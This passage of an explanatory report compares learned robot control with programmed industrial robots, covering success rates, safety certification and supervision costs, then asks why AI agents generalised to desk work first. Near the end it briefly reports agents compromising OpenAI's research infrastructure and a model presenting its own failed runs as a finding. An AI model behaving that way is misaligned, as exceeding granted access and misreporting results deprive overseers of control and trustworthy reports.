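The variety of a robot's training data matters as well as the amount. When Ai and colleagues removed the fifth of their robot data with the most varied tasks, π0.7 did much worse on short tasks that nobody had demonstrated. Removing a random fifth lowered its performance much less.

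### Helix: slow understanding, fast control

*Helix*, from Figure, an American company that makes humanoid robots, describes another way to divide the work, using two networks that run at different speeds. "System 2", a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, processes the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second. It passes the result, condensed into a list of numbers, to "System 1", a network with 80 million parameters that sends commands to the robot's upper body 200 times a second.

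System 1 also receives camera images directly, so if an object slips, it can adjust the fingers without waiting for System 2. π0.7 also has a large network for understanding and a smaller one for movement, but its small network plans a chunk of movement at a time. Both Helix networks run on two low-power processors inside the robot, so the robot doesn't need a connection to a data centre.

Figure trained Helix on about 500 hours of remotely controlled robot work. A vision-language model generated the instruction that each recording might have followed, so people did not have to write them. Helix uses ordinary regression instead of flow matching, so in principle it is more prone to the averaging problem in the mug example. Consistent demonstrations would reduce that risk.

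A humanoid also has to keep its balance while it works. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes an added network, "System 0", a small one that coordinates the whole body 1,000 times a second. Figure trained it in simulation, using more than 1,000 hours of human motion data, and says it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Helix 02 therefore uses a learned network for the fast control of the joints, which π0.7 leaves to a conventional controller.

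### Folding shirts with industrial arms

π0.7 can also control arms that factories already use. In one experiment, Ai and colleagues ran it on a pair of UR5e arms, a later version of the UR5 cobot, with simple two-finger grippers. A plant could buy the same arms and program them with stored positions.

The training data included other tasks done by the UR5e arms and shirt folding by a smaller, lighter two-armed robot, but no laundry folding by the UR5e.

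Copying the small robot's joint angles to the larger arms would not work, because the same angles put the grippers in different places. Inverse kinematics could correct the positions, but the larger arms also needed to grip the cloth differently. On the small robot, human operators often tilted the gripper to pinch the fabric against the table. On the UR5e, π0.7 approached the cloth vertically, which suited the position of the arms.

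For comparison, ten experienced operators tried to fold a shirt by controlling the UR5e arms remotely. They averaged 375 hours of practice on various robots but had never folded a shirt with these arms. Each made three attempts without a warm-up.

| | Successful folds | Average share of the task completed |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 with subgoal images | 80% | 85.6% |
| Human operators steering the arms | 80.6% | 90.9% |

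With only 30 human attempts, the small difference in success rates means little. The human operators were also using unfamiliar equipment and would probably have improved with practice. Someone folding the shirt by hand would rarely fail.

Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model folded laundry much better than the company's earlier models, π0.5 and π0.6, did on the same arms. The improvement must therefore have come from the software and its training data, so much of the difference between a programmed robot and a more general-purpose one lies in the control system.

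The result could also make training cheaper. The UR5e arms are heavy and hard to steer precisely. If skills transfer reliably, a company can collect demonstrations on a light, inexpensive robot and use them to train a model for heavier industrial arms.

### Tasks that nobody demonstrated

A stronger test of generality is a task for which the developers collected no demonstrations on any robot. Ai and colleagues found that π0.7 could do some short tasks of this kind from an instruction alone, such as pressing the plunger of a French press, wiping headphones with a cloth and scooping rice into a cooker.

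Longer tasks needed more help. In Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), someone told the robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. After a few false starts, the robot did part of the job but didn't finish. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, with instructions such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato".

The engineers then used those spoken instructions to train the network that chooses the next step. In five tasks, including the air fryer, the robot could then work roughly as well without a coach as it had with one. Nobody had to steer the arms through the task. This is much closer to training a new employee than to programming a work cell, but it only works if the robot can already carry out each step.

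With such a large dataset, it is hard to tell whether a task is new to the model. After a long search, Physical Intelligence found two of its own recordings in which a robot handled an air fryer's basket, and some related material in a public dataset. None of these showed the whole task, so the model was probably combining pieces of other tasks. Ai and colleagues argue that whether a task is entirely new to the model or combines pieces of others matters little to users, who get a new task done without collecting new data either way.

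Success rates were often above 90% on tasks in the training data but fell to between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. A factory would rarely accept a machine that fails one time in five, so commercial users still train the model on their own tasks.

### The work of setting up a new job

Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) describes how customers use the company's online service to adapt a model to a particular job. They collect demonstrations on their own robot, upload them and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on those demonstrations. They then test the model on the robot and use its failures to decide which demonstrations to collect next. The problems ranged from an inside-out garment to a manufactured part that landed in the wrong position, but the procedure was much the same.

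| | Programmed work cell | Robot with a fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying the job | An engineer stores positions and writes the program | A person demonstrates the job many times |
| Presenting the parts | Fixtures and feeders hold each part in a known place | Parts can vary within the range that the training covered |
| Testing | Check the path and the signals, then touch up positions | Run many attempts and count the failures |
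| Correcting a fault | Change a position, a setting or a line of code | Collect examples of the difficult situation and train again |
| Changing the product | Often a new fixture and program | Often more demonstrations, and sometimes a new gripper |

The number of demonstrations a robot needs to learn a task varies widely. Figure, which was promoting its own alternative, wrote that teaching a robot one new behaviour usually took either hours of expert programming or thousands of demonstrations. The survey *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* reports that the openly available model OpenVLA needed 10 to 150 demonstrations for a new task. The survey's expert assessor considered 150 too many for industrial use.

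Almond, a company that builds two-armed robots, gives an idea of the time involved. Its robot removes rough edges from spacers that go into the robot's own assembly, using a model that the team obtained after four days of work with the Physical Intelligence service. If that meant one engineer working eight hours a day at $100 an hour, the labour would cost $3,200. For a part with the same costs as the welded door, $0.50 by hand and $0.10 by robot, the break-even volume would be

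$3,200 / ($0.50 − $0.10) = 8,000 parts

The new fixture and program in the welding example needed 25,000 parts to break even. But this comparison assumes the learned robot is as fast as the programmed one and needs no more attention. If slower work, computing charges and human help raised its running cost to $0.30 a part, it would need 16,000 parts to break even. Learned control lowers the cost of setting up a job but can raise the cost of each part.

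Companies that deploy these robots still pay people to help them. Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts from Weave, whose robots fold laundry, and Ultra, whose robots pack online orders. Both companies had fine-tuned its models for their own work but still used remote staff to step in when a robot had trouble. These interventions also produce training data. After Physical Intelligence added Weave's data to the general training of its π0.6 model, before fine-tuning, interventions per load of laundry fell by half and repeated missed grasps fell by 42%. Data from one customer's robots can therefore improve a model that other customers also use, whereas a technician's repair to a programmed cell normally improves only that cell.

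The survey ranks robot control in five levels by how much engineering a new task needs. The first level is fixed programs, the second is programs that adjust to sensor readings, and the third is learned systems for a single problem. Foundational systems, the fourth level, can learn new tasks with little fine-tuning. Generalist systems, the fifth, need only an instruction or a demonstration on the spot. Physical Intelligence's customers are working at the fourth level. The French press and rice cooker experiments are early examples of the fifth, but their success rates are too low for most businesses to use.

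### What learned control gives up

A programmed arm follows nearly the same path every time. An engineer can run the path slowly, measure how far it stays from a clamp and expect the same distance on the next ten thousand parts. A learned model calculates a new path from each set of images. If it uses flow matching, it also starts from random numbers, so two identical scenes can produce different movements. Testing can show that the robot usually avoids the clamp, but can't guarantee that it always will.

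Robots that learn their tasks fail less predictably than programmed ones. When a panel is out of place in a programmed welding cell, all the welds are off by the same amount, and a technician can soon work out why. A learned robot may cope with the moved panel and then fail because of a reflection or an unusual fold in a piece of cloth. No line of code contains the fault, and retraining the robot to correct it can change its behaviour in other situations.

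Small errors can also add up over a long task. If each of 20 steps succeeds 99% of the time and the robot can't recover from a mistake, it completes the whole task only about 82% of the time. Learned robots can often try again after a missed grasp, which a simple program can't do unless an engineer has planned for it. Retrying makes up for some of the lost reliability, but it takes time.

A robot that depends on a distant computer can also fail because of its network connection. Most of the applications in the October account ran their models over the internet, and some customers had connection problems. A welding cell's controller sits beside the robot and doesn't need an outside connection to finish a weld.

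Safety certification is probably the hardest problem. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, point out that AI perception is probabilistic while industrial safety standards require deterministic behaviour. A conventional safety circuit follows a fixed rule, such as stopping the arm whenever the gate opens. An assessor can examine its switches and wiring and estimate how often they will fail.

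*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. For the safety functions of Class II robots, which are all but the smallest and weakest, the new edition specifies "performance level d", which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. A company would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure to show with 95% confidence, by testing alone, that a learned model met that limit. This would take a hundred robots running day and night nearly three and a half years, and a retrained model would in principle have to start again.

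The requirement applies only to safety functions, however. A company can let a learned model choose the movements while a separate, certified system limits the arm's speed or stops it when someone comes too close. Huang and colleagues built a prototype of this kind. A language model turns written safety rules into explicit checks, and two sets of hardware run perception and control in parallel so the system can tolerate a fault. The prototype is a step towards performance level d but is not certified.

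European law makes a similar distinction. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) sets safety requirements for machinery and, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, applies from 20 January 2027. The equipment that will need an outside assessment includes safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, according to a European Parliament summary. A manufacturer can probably keep a model that folds shirts out of this category by using conventional components for the safety functions.

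Published research rarely addresses these requirements. Of the 324 robot models in the *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* survey, only 3.4%, or about 11, met at least one of its safety and compliance criteria. The true share may be higher, because the survey used a language model to grade each robot model from a single paper and counted anything unclear as a failure. In a check of three papers, that grader missed 23% of the criteria that a human expert considered met. Even so, a factory can't rely on safety features that the developer hasn't documented.

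A certified stop is also easier to add to an arm bolted to the floor, which can brake and hold its position, than to a humanoid, which has to keep balancing. Cutting the power to a humanoid's motors may make it fall on someone nearby.

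## How well do general-purpose robots work today?

General-purpose robots can now do a few household chores in homes that are new to them, but they fail too often to be left alone. A humanoid tested by its maker in September 2026 finished the whole chore in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%. Some factory robots do far better, but they repeat one task at one station.

### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure, the company behind the Helix models, ran the 420-attempt test. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced on 17 September that it had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The company tested its Figure 03 robot in them, which is 173 cm tall and weighs 61 kg. A new model, Helix 2.5, controlled the robot while it tidied a living room, folded towels or made a bed. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, gives the rules and results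 from Figure's write-up.

The robot made 140 attempts at each chore, or between four and five per home. Before each attempt, staff scattered toys over the floor and furniture, dropped crumpled towels or messed up the bedding. To succeed, the robot had to put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, fold four towels and put them in a basket, or pull two pillows and both top corners of the duvet to the head of the bed and spread the duvet flat. Figure gave no credit for a partly finished chore. If someone had to step in for safety, the attempt ended and counted as a failure.

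| Chore | Full successes | Same network without pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Making the bed | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| Folding towels | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Tidying toys | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| All three | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

Figure's text gives the last percentage as 9%, although 35 out of 420 is 8.3%. Chance alone could move the 56% by about five percentage points either way, or somewhat more because attempts in the same home share a bed and a layout. That is far too little to explain the gap between the two columns.

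Figure calls the result "zero-shot", meaning here that the homes and objects were new. Figure had collected no data in the 30 homes. An AI model and then a person checked that the toys, towels and bedding did not appear in the training data for the chores. The sofas, beds and folding surfaces were those already in each home.

Figure had already fine-tuned Helix 2.5 on each chore with data from other places, and it used a separate fixed version of the model for each one. The test is good evidence that the robot can work in unfamiliar surroundings, but it doesn't measure whether the robot can do an unfamiliar task. Someone who wanted it to load a dishwasher would still have to supply training data for that.

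Rented homes may also be easier than lived-in ones. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, points out that rented homes may lack Lego on the carpet and a charging cable down the side of the sofa. The same report describes the evaluation as blind, which normally means the scorers didn't know which model was running. Blind scoring removes one source of bias, but Figure still chose the homes, the chores and the scoring rules.

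### Where the improvement came from

In the table, "pretraining" means training on Index, Figure's collection of videos of people doing everyday activities. Both versions of the network had the same design and the same training data for the chores, but one started from random numbers and the other from what it had learned from Index. The difference between 8% and 56% is therefore a fair measure of what the videos contributed.

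However, a network that starts from random numbers is easy to beat. Helix 02, the previous model, started from a vision-language model that already recognised everyday objects, and the test doesn't show how much better Index is than that more usual starting point. Figure does report that Helix 2.5 reached a similar success rate to Helix 02 with half as much chore data, even though Helix 02 had the advantage of training data from the place where it worked.

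Helix 2.5 may well have learned from many videos of people making beds, even though none of the three chores made up more than 1.9% of the Index data. People upload about 35 minutes of video every second, or 50,400 hours a day. Before any filtering, 1.9% of one day's uploads would be about 960 hours.

Figure also trained the model on four sizes of Index dataset, each double the last. With each doubling, the model got better at predicting the robot's next movement, and the results from the three smaller datasets were enough to forecast the result for the largest almost exactly. Figure treats this as a reason to buy much more computing power. But the trend is in prediction error, and no formula converts that into a success rate at chores, so a forecaster can't use it to work out how much data would raise that rate from 56% to 90%.

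### How long the chores took

Figure's rules allowed one minute for each toy, three for each towel, and one for each pillow and each side of the duvet, so an attempt could take up to 15 minutes for the toys, 12 for the towels and four for the bed.

智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reports that in Figure's demonstration video, the robot took about a minute and a half to tidy, with a person handing it the basket, and more than five minutes to fold four towels. These were single successful runs in a promotional video, so they are probably better than average. Even so, most people could fold four towels much faster.

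### What 56% means for a single toy or towel

Competitors criticised the result. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) quotes Tony Zhao, co-founder of the home-robot company Sunday Robotics, who pointed to the 183 failures and wrote that useful work requires both generalisation and reliability. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing his own humanoid systems, said the figures prove that robots trained by imitation do not generalise at all.

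Ensslen's conclusion depends on a strict definition, in which a robot generalises only if it succeeds on every attempt in a new place. Figure recorded at least one success in every home, which would be very unlikely if the robot's skills were tied to the places where it had trained. Zhao's objection is harder to answer, because a robot that breaks a glass or trips over a child on a bad attempt is not much use, even if it can work in many kinds of home.

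Sunday Robotics reports that its model ACT-2 folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%. Comparing this with Figure's 62% for towels is misleading, because each of Sunday's attempts involved one garment, while each of Figure's involved four towels and a basket. If a robot has the same chance p of handling each item, regardless of how it does on the others, its chance of handling all n items is pⁿ, so its success rate per item is the nth root of its rate for the whole chore.

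| Chore | Items | Success on the whole chore | Implied success per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | About 14 toys | 40% | 94% |
| Making the bed | 2 pillows, 2 duvet corners | 67% | 91% |
| Folding towels | 4 towels | 62% | 89% |

On this rough estimate, Figure's robot folds about 89% of towels correctly, and Sunday's folds 99% of garments correctly. The gap is still large, at one failure in nine compared with one in 112, but it is smaller than it appears from the headline figures.

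The toys had the highest success rate for each item but the lowest for the whole chore, because there were more of them. To tidy all 14 toys 90% of the time, the robot would need to succeed with about 99.25% of individual toys, which means failing about one-eighth as often as it does now.

### Three models on the same robots

Developers usually test their own models on their own tasks, so the scores are hard to compare. Lou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *LM-X*, tested three models on the same robots with the same training data for each task. They are not neutral, because one of the three was their own model, LM-X, built by a Shanghai humanoid robot company and a China Telecom subsidiary. The other two were NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 and Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which is older than π0.7.

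Lou and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 500 to 1,200 recordings of every task and then gave it 20 attempts.

| Task | LM-X | GR00T N1.7 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a roll of tape | 65% | 75% | 45% |
| Precision part insertion | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Organising tableware | 90% | 20% | 15% |
| Folding cloth | 80% | 60% | 30% |
| Inserting a battery | 40% | 35% | 50% |
| Placing bottles, two arms | 90% | 75% | 40% |
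| Placing a bottle, one arm | 70% | 70% | 75% |
| Average | 73.5% | 50.7% | 36.4% |

The figure for precision insertion is doubtful. Lou and colleagues list it as 80%, but some of their other totals add up only if it was 60%, which would bring LM-X's average down to about 71%. Twenty attempts is also a small sample, so a robot that succeeds 16 times could have a true success rate anywhere between about 56% and 94%.

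The averages are still informative because the robots had trained on these same tasks, with at least 500 recordings of each, which made the tests easier than Figure's in one important respect. Even so, the best model failed about a quarter of the time.

No model was best at everything, so a buyer can't infer from a model's average how well it will do a particular job. π0.5 had the lowest average but did best at inserting a battery, a job a factory might want done. Results were also uneven when Lou and colleagues tested LM-X on 50 simulated tasks, with 100 attempts at each. It averaged 74.1%, against 55.4% for GR00T, but it scored 100% at pressing an alarm clock and 25% at hitting a block with a hammer.

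### Which changes hurt most

In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) report that moving the object hurts a robot's performance most, and moving the camera hurts it almost as much. Their test is closer to an independent one, since the team works at the University of Minnesota and fine-tuned the model it tested, Physical Intelligence's early π0, itself.

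Liao and colleagues used a single UR5e arm with one camera on its wrist and another overlooking the table. The robot had to pick up a blue block, set a cup upright, or take the lid off a pot and put a green block inside. They divided the table into a grid of 121 positions and combined these with three table heights and three places for the overhead camera. After excluding arrangements that the arm couldn't reach or in which the objects overlapped, they tested all 2,331 remaining combinations. At about a minute each, that is 39 hours of testing. Many published evaluations use fewer than 15 attempts per task.

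The training demonstrations covered only two opposite quarters of the table, two of the heights and two of the camera positions, so the team could compare familiar conditions with unfamiliar ones.

| What changed | Size of the change | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the object | About 15 cm | Largest |
| Position of the overhead camera | About 75 cm | Slightly smaller |
| Height of the table | 2.5 cm | Smallest |

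Liao and colleagues point out that the ranking depends on the size of each change. A table 30 cm higher might have caused more trouble than a displaced block. They also gave partial credit, such as for touching the block without lifting it, so their scores measure something different from Figure's all-or-nothing success rate. Still, the results broadly agree with earlier benchmarks, which found that learned models are less affected by new lighting or a new background than by a new camera angle or starting position.

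The effects roughly added up. If a new camera position lowered the robot's score by one point and a new table height lowered it by half a point, changing both lowered it by about a point and a half. This is a problem for robots in homes, where the furniture, the objects and the robot's viewpoint all change together. It may be one reason Figure needed so much varied video.

A factory can avoid much of the problem by bolting down the camera and delivering parts to the same area of the table. This brings back some of the work cell that a general-purpose robot was supposed to make unnecessary. The factory doesn't need to place parts exactly, though, because a learned model can handle a part anywhere in the area its demonstrations covered.

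Collecting more demonstrations doesn't always help. Liao and colleagues found that π0 did much worse on the lowest table than on the highest, although it had the same number of demonstrations for each. In a few positions, its performance fell after they added demonstrations.

### Trials in factories

The best-known factory trial of a humanoid took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure 02, the predecessor of the robot in the household test, handled more than 90,000 components there and contributed to over 30,000 vehicles (Fox, 2026, *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*). That is about three components per vehicle, a tiny part of the work of building one. The totals show that the robot worked for a long time, but its success rate can't be calculated without a count of errors. Humanoids at BMW are still slower than people.

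Two other trials produced more useful figures. Aitu reports that its garment robot separates fabric successfully 97% of the time and is roughly 20–30% as efficient as a person. PIABOT reports that its G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks without an error, at 12.9 seconds each, compared with 18 seconds for a worker.

| Robot | Reliability | Speed compared with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid at BMW | More than 90,000 components handled; no error rate | Slower |
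| Aitu's garment robot | 97% success at separating fabric | Roughly 20–30% of human efficiency |
| PIABOT's G2 | No errors in 2,283 tasks | 12.9 seconds against 18 |

Fabric is difficult for robots because it bends and sticks to itself, so 97% is a respectable result. Speed is a bigger obstacle. At 20–30% of human efficiency, a robot working 24 hours a day would do 4.8 to 7.2 hours of a person's work, less than one worker does in an eight-hour shift, even if it never stopped for faults or maintenance.

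The G2 takes 12.9 seconds per task, so it completes 279 tasks an hour, compared with 200 for the worker. But this result covers one repeated task at one station, conditions that suit an ordinary industrial robot, and a programmed arm might do the task just as well. A robot that learns its tasks would have the advantage if staff could move it to a different station the following week with little extra work, which a long run at a single station can't test.

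### Why 99% is not enough

Suppose a robot has to complete 100 steps in a row, such as picking up and fitting 50 parts, and succeeds at each step 99% of the time. If it can't recover from a mistake, its chance of finishing is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A robot that succeeds at each step 99% of the time would fail a 100-step job nearly two times out of three. Raising the success rate per step to 99.9% gives it a 90% chance of finishing. To finish 99% of the time, it can fail only about once in 10,000 steps.

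If a robot notices and corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes, a 1% error rate per step effectively falls to 0.1%, and the chance of finishing the task rises from 37% to 90%. When Helix 2.5 missed a toy or lost its grip on the duvet, it could sometimes recover by stepping back, repositioning itself and trying again. The implied success rates per item in the household test already include these recoveries.

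A single demonstration can't reveal an error rate of one in 10,000, and neither can a run of 2,283 tasks. If the true error rate is p, the chance of completing 2,283 tasks without an error is (1 − p)²²⁸³. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect run is the one that would produce such a run 5% of the time:

(1 − p)²²⁸³ = 0.05

p ≈ 3 / 2,283 ≈ 0.13%

The G2's true error rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to about one in 760. At 12.9 seconds per task, one in 760 would mean an error every 2.7 hours, or about three per shift. The range is this wide because the whole run of 2,283 tasks amounts to only 8.2 hours of continuous work. Showing with the same confidence that the error rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tasks without an error, or 13 to 14 shifts. The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same, but a new batch of parts or a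 knocked camera could suddenly change the error rate.

Errors are more disruptive in a factory than in a demonstration because they hold up other machines. In a hypothetical line of 30 stations, each station handles 1,000 parts per eight-hour shift. If any station fails, the whole line stops for five minutes while someone clears the fault.

| Success rate at each station | Stops per shift on the whole line | Time needed to clear them |
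|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 25 hours |
| 99.9% | 30 | 2.5 hours |
| 99.99% | 3 | 15 minutes |

At 99% the line could never finish its shift, and even at 99.9% it would lose almost a third of the day. Real plants keep small stocks of parts between stations so one fault doesn't stop the whole line, but those stocks take up space and run out during a long stoppage. An unnoticed mistake can be worse than a stop, because later stations keep working on the defective part.

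Mistakes matter less in some jobs. A robot that sorts returned clothes can drop a shirt and pick it up again without delaying anyone. Robots that succeed about 95% of the time may be useful for this kind of work long before they are reliable enough for an assembly line.

### What human supervision costs

Companies can make up for low reliability by paying people to help the robots. The cost depends mainly on how often a robot needs help and how long each call takes. For example, a robot might handle 60 parts an hour with help from a remote operator who costs $30 an hour and spends two minutes on each call. Doing the same work by hand, at the same pace and wage, would cost $0.50 a part in labor.

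| Parts that need help | Operator's time per robot-hour | Cost of help per part | Most robots one operator could serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24 minutes | $0.20 | 2.5 |
| 2% | 2.4 minutes | $0.02 | 25 |
| 0.2% | 14 seconds | $0.002 | 250 |

With a 20% failure rate, help would cost two-fifths as much as a worker, not counting the cost of the robot. At 2%, help would be a minor expense. In practice, one operator would serve fewer robots than the last column shows, because several robots may need help at once and all but one would have to wait.

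The table also assumes that the robot can tell when it needs help. If it can't, someone has to watch it all the time. An operator who watches a single robot costs $0.50 a part, the same as doing the job by hand, so the robot would save nothing.

Detecting failures automatically is therefore worth a lot of money, and LM-X is intended to help by estimating how uncertain each movement is. A sudden rise in uncertainty triggers an alarm, which Lou and colleagues set to go off wrongly in 10% of successful runs. At that setting, the alarm came 1.54 seconds before a failure on average. That is long enough to stop an arm automatically, but too short for a distant operator to look at the scene and take over. On a robot that handled 60 parts an hour, the false alarms would also interrupt about six successful attempts an hour.

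Home robots can need much more help than this. The company 1X takes orders from households for Neo, a humanoid that costs $20,000. According to 爱范儿, a remote operator wearing a virtual-reality headset has to take over for almost anything complicated, such as fetching water from the fridge, loading a dishwasher or folding a sweater. While the operator is in control, the robot saves no labour. If it works at half a person's speed, an hour of housework takes two hours of the operator's time, or $60 at the wage in the example. 1X uses recordings of this work to train its model, which may eventually reduce the need for operators, but until then the company has to pay for both the robot and the operator.

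## Why did machines become general at desk work before manual work?

How hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for machines. Most people would find loading a dishwasher much easier than a research task that takes a skilled person half a day. Yet 1X's home robot needs a remote operator to load a dishwasher, while an AI agent can finish such a research task without help in about two cases out of five.

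In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. Marvin Minsky, Rodney Brooks and others made similar observations in the 1980s, and researchers now call the pattern Moravec's paradox.

Factory robots are not an exception to it, because their work cells remove most of the need for perception.

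The paradox doesn't explain why machines became general, though. A draughts program in 1988 could play only draughts. Machines that could do many kinds of desk work didn't appear until the 2020s, and a good explanation has to account for that timing.

### Evolution or data?

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent, so natural selection has had far longer to refine the skills used in picking up a mug than those used in algebra. People use the older skills without conscious effort. Minsky added that people are least aware of what their minds do best. In 1988 nobody could write down how they recognised a mug, although a programmer could write down the rules of draughts.

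The evolutionary explanation accounts well for the failures of hand-written programs, but less well for machines that learn from examples. Neural networks became good at recognising everyday objects in photographs in the early 2010s, after researchers had assembled more than a million labelled pictures. Programs that could write a passable essay came several years later. If evolutionary age determined difficulty, essay writing should have come long before object recognition. Balance is an ancient skill too, yet Figure trained its humanoid's balance network in simulation, where practice is easy to provide. Evolutionary history also can't explain the timing, because it was the same in 1988 as in the 2020s.

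The supply of examples grew, as did the computing power to learn from them. Meta said in 2024 that it had trained its Llama 3 language models on more than 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. That is about 11 trillion words, which would take one person around 750 million hours to read at 250 words a minute. Figure trained the first Helix model on about 500 hours of remotely controlled robot work. The reading time is 1.5 million times as long, though an hour of reading is not equivalent to an hour of robot control.

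People wrote most of that text for their own purposes and put it online, so developers could collect it cheaply. It also has the same form as the work developers want from the model. A computer program on the internet is a finished piece of programming, whereas a video of someone plastering a wall doesn't show how hard they pressed the trowel.

Collecting 750 million hours of robot demonstrations would cost about $22 billion in wages at $30 an hour. The AI industry could afford that, since *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts companies' AI-related investment at more than $1 trillion this year. Finding enough robots would be harder, because the 7,000 or so full-size humanoids that suppliers sold in 2025 would need about 15 years to record that many hours at 20 hours a day.

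The evolutionary explanation still helps account for the missing examples. People handle objects without thinking about it, so they rarely describe how they do it. Recipe writers tell cooks to fold in the egg whites but not how to hold the spatula. But the data explanation is more useful to forecasters because the supply of robot data can grow.

### Practice is cheaper on a computer

Developers also improve models by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that succeed. A computer can start thousands of programming attempts at once, test each one and delete the failures. A robot makes one attempt at a time, and someone usually has to put the objects back afterwards. Liao and colleagues needed about a minute for each trial with their robot arm, so ten million trials would take one arm about 19 years. Simulation can replace some of this practice, but cloth, liquids and the friction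 between fingers and objects are hard to simulate accurately.

Mistakes on a computer also usually do less harm than physical ones, such as a broken glass or an injury, because they are easier to undo. An office worker can discard a bad draft, for example. The difference shrinks when an agent has access to important systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that in July the company temporarily shut down a service used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

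The two kinds of machine differ most in how easily they can be copied. A company can run another copy of a trained agent on any suitable server, and the copy has all the original's skills. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). An employer would need about two robots per employee, running around the clock, to get that many hours of physical work. Robots can share a learned model too, but somebody has to build, deliver and repair each robot.

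Office work also happened to suit general-purpose machines. Lawyers, accountants and programmers all use text, a screen, a keyboard and a mouse, so an agent that can operate one program can try another without new hardware, whereas a robot that moves from folding shirts to tightening bolts may need a different gripper.

### How general are agents now?

Agents already do many unrelated kinds of computer work. OpenAI's listed uses for its GPT-6 Astra model include filling in forms, updating customer records, analysing scientific data and testing websites. On OSWorld 2.0, a set of tests in which an agent operates a computer, the model scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes.

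OpenAI's departments use one agent, Codex, for very different jobs, whereas a factory would have to build a separate machine for each department. OpenAI reports that its average lawyer or recruiter now produces more than 85% of their AI output with Codex. Between November 2025 and June 2026, median use rose 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal department. However, OpenAI's staff are hardly typical, and heavy use doesn't prove that the work is good.

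The best evidence on reliability comes from research work. *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI's second report with that main title, estimated how often agents completed tasks from researchers without anyone stepping in.

| Time the task would take a person | Completed in March 2026 | Completed in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the type of task. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

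Part of the improvement since March may have come from the researchers learning to choose tasks that suit agents, as The Rundown AI points out that they changed which tasks they delegated. The scoring is also imperfect, because in its September report OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. OpenAI also found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

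Models did much worse when Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, tested them on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and marked the results against requirements that an employee would have to meet. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised all of their work.

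Some of the failures were errors of judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart.

Epoch repeated the test in November with six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the staff standard on any task, although Fable 5.2's average was 82%.

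### How both results can be true

OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks, and Epoch's best model completes none, partly because an average score on a list of requirements is very different from the share of tasks completed. As with Figure's household chores, small failures compound. A model that met each of 20 independent requirements 82% of the time would meet all 20 only about 2% of the time. To meet all 20 in 46% of attempts, it would need to meet each one about 96% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, but a model can still do most of a job well and almost never produce work that needs no correction.

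The tasks also differed. OpenAI's researchers chose what to delegate, and people tend to delegate work they expect to get back finished. Epoch chose tasks its staff do, including open-ended ones, and Hong and colleagues found that the models did better on clearly defined tasks. An earlier paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the length of task an agent can complete varies by a large factor between fields.

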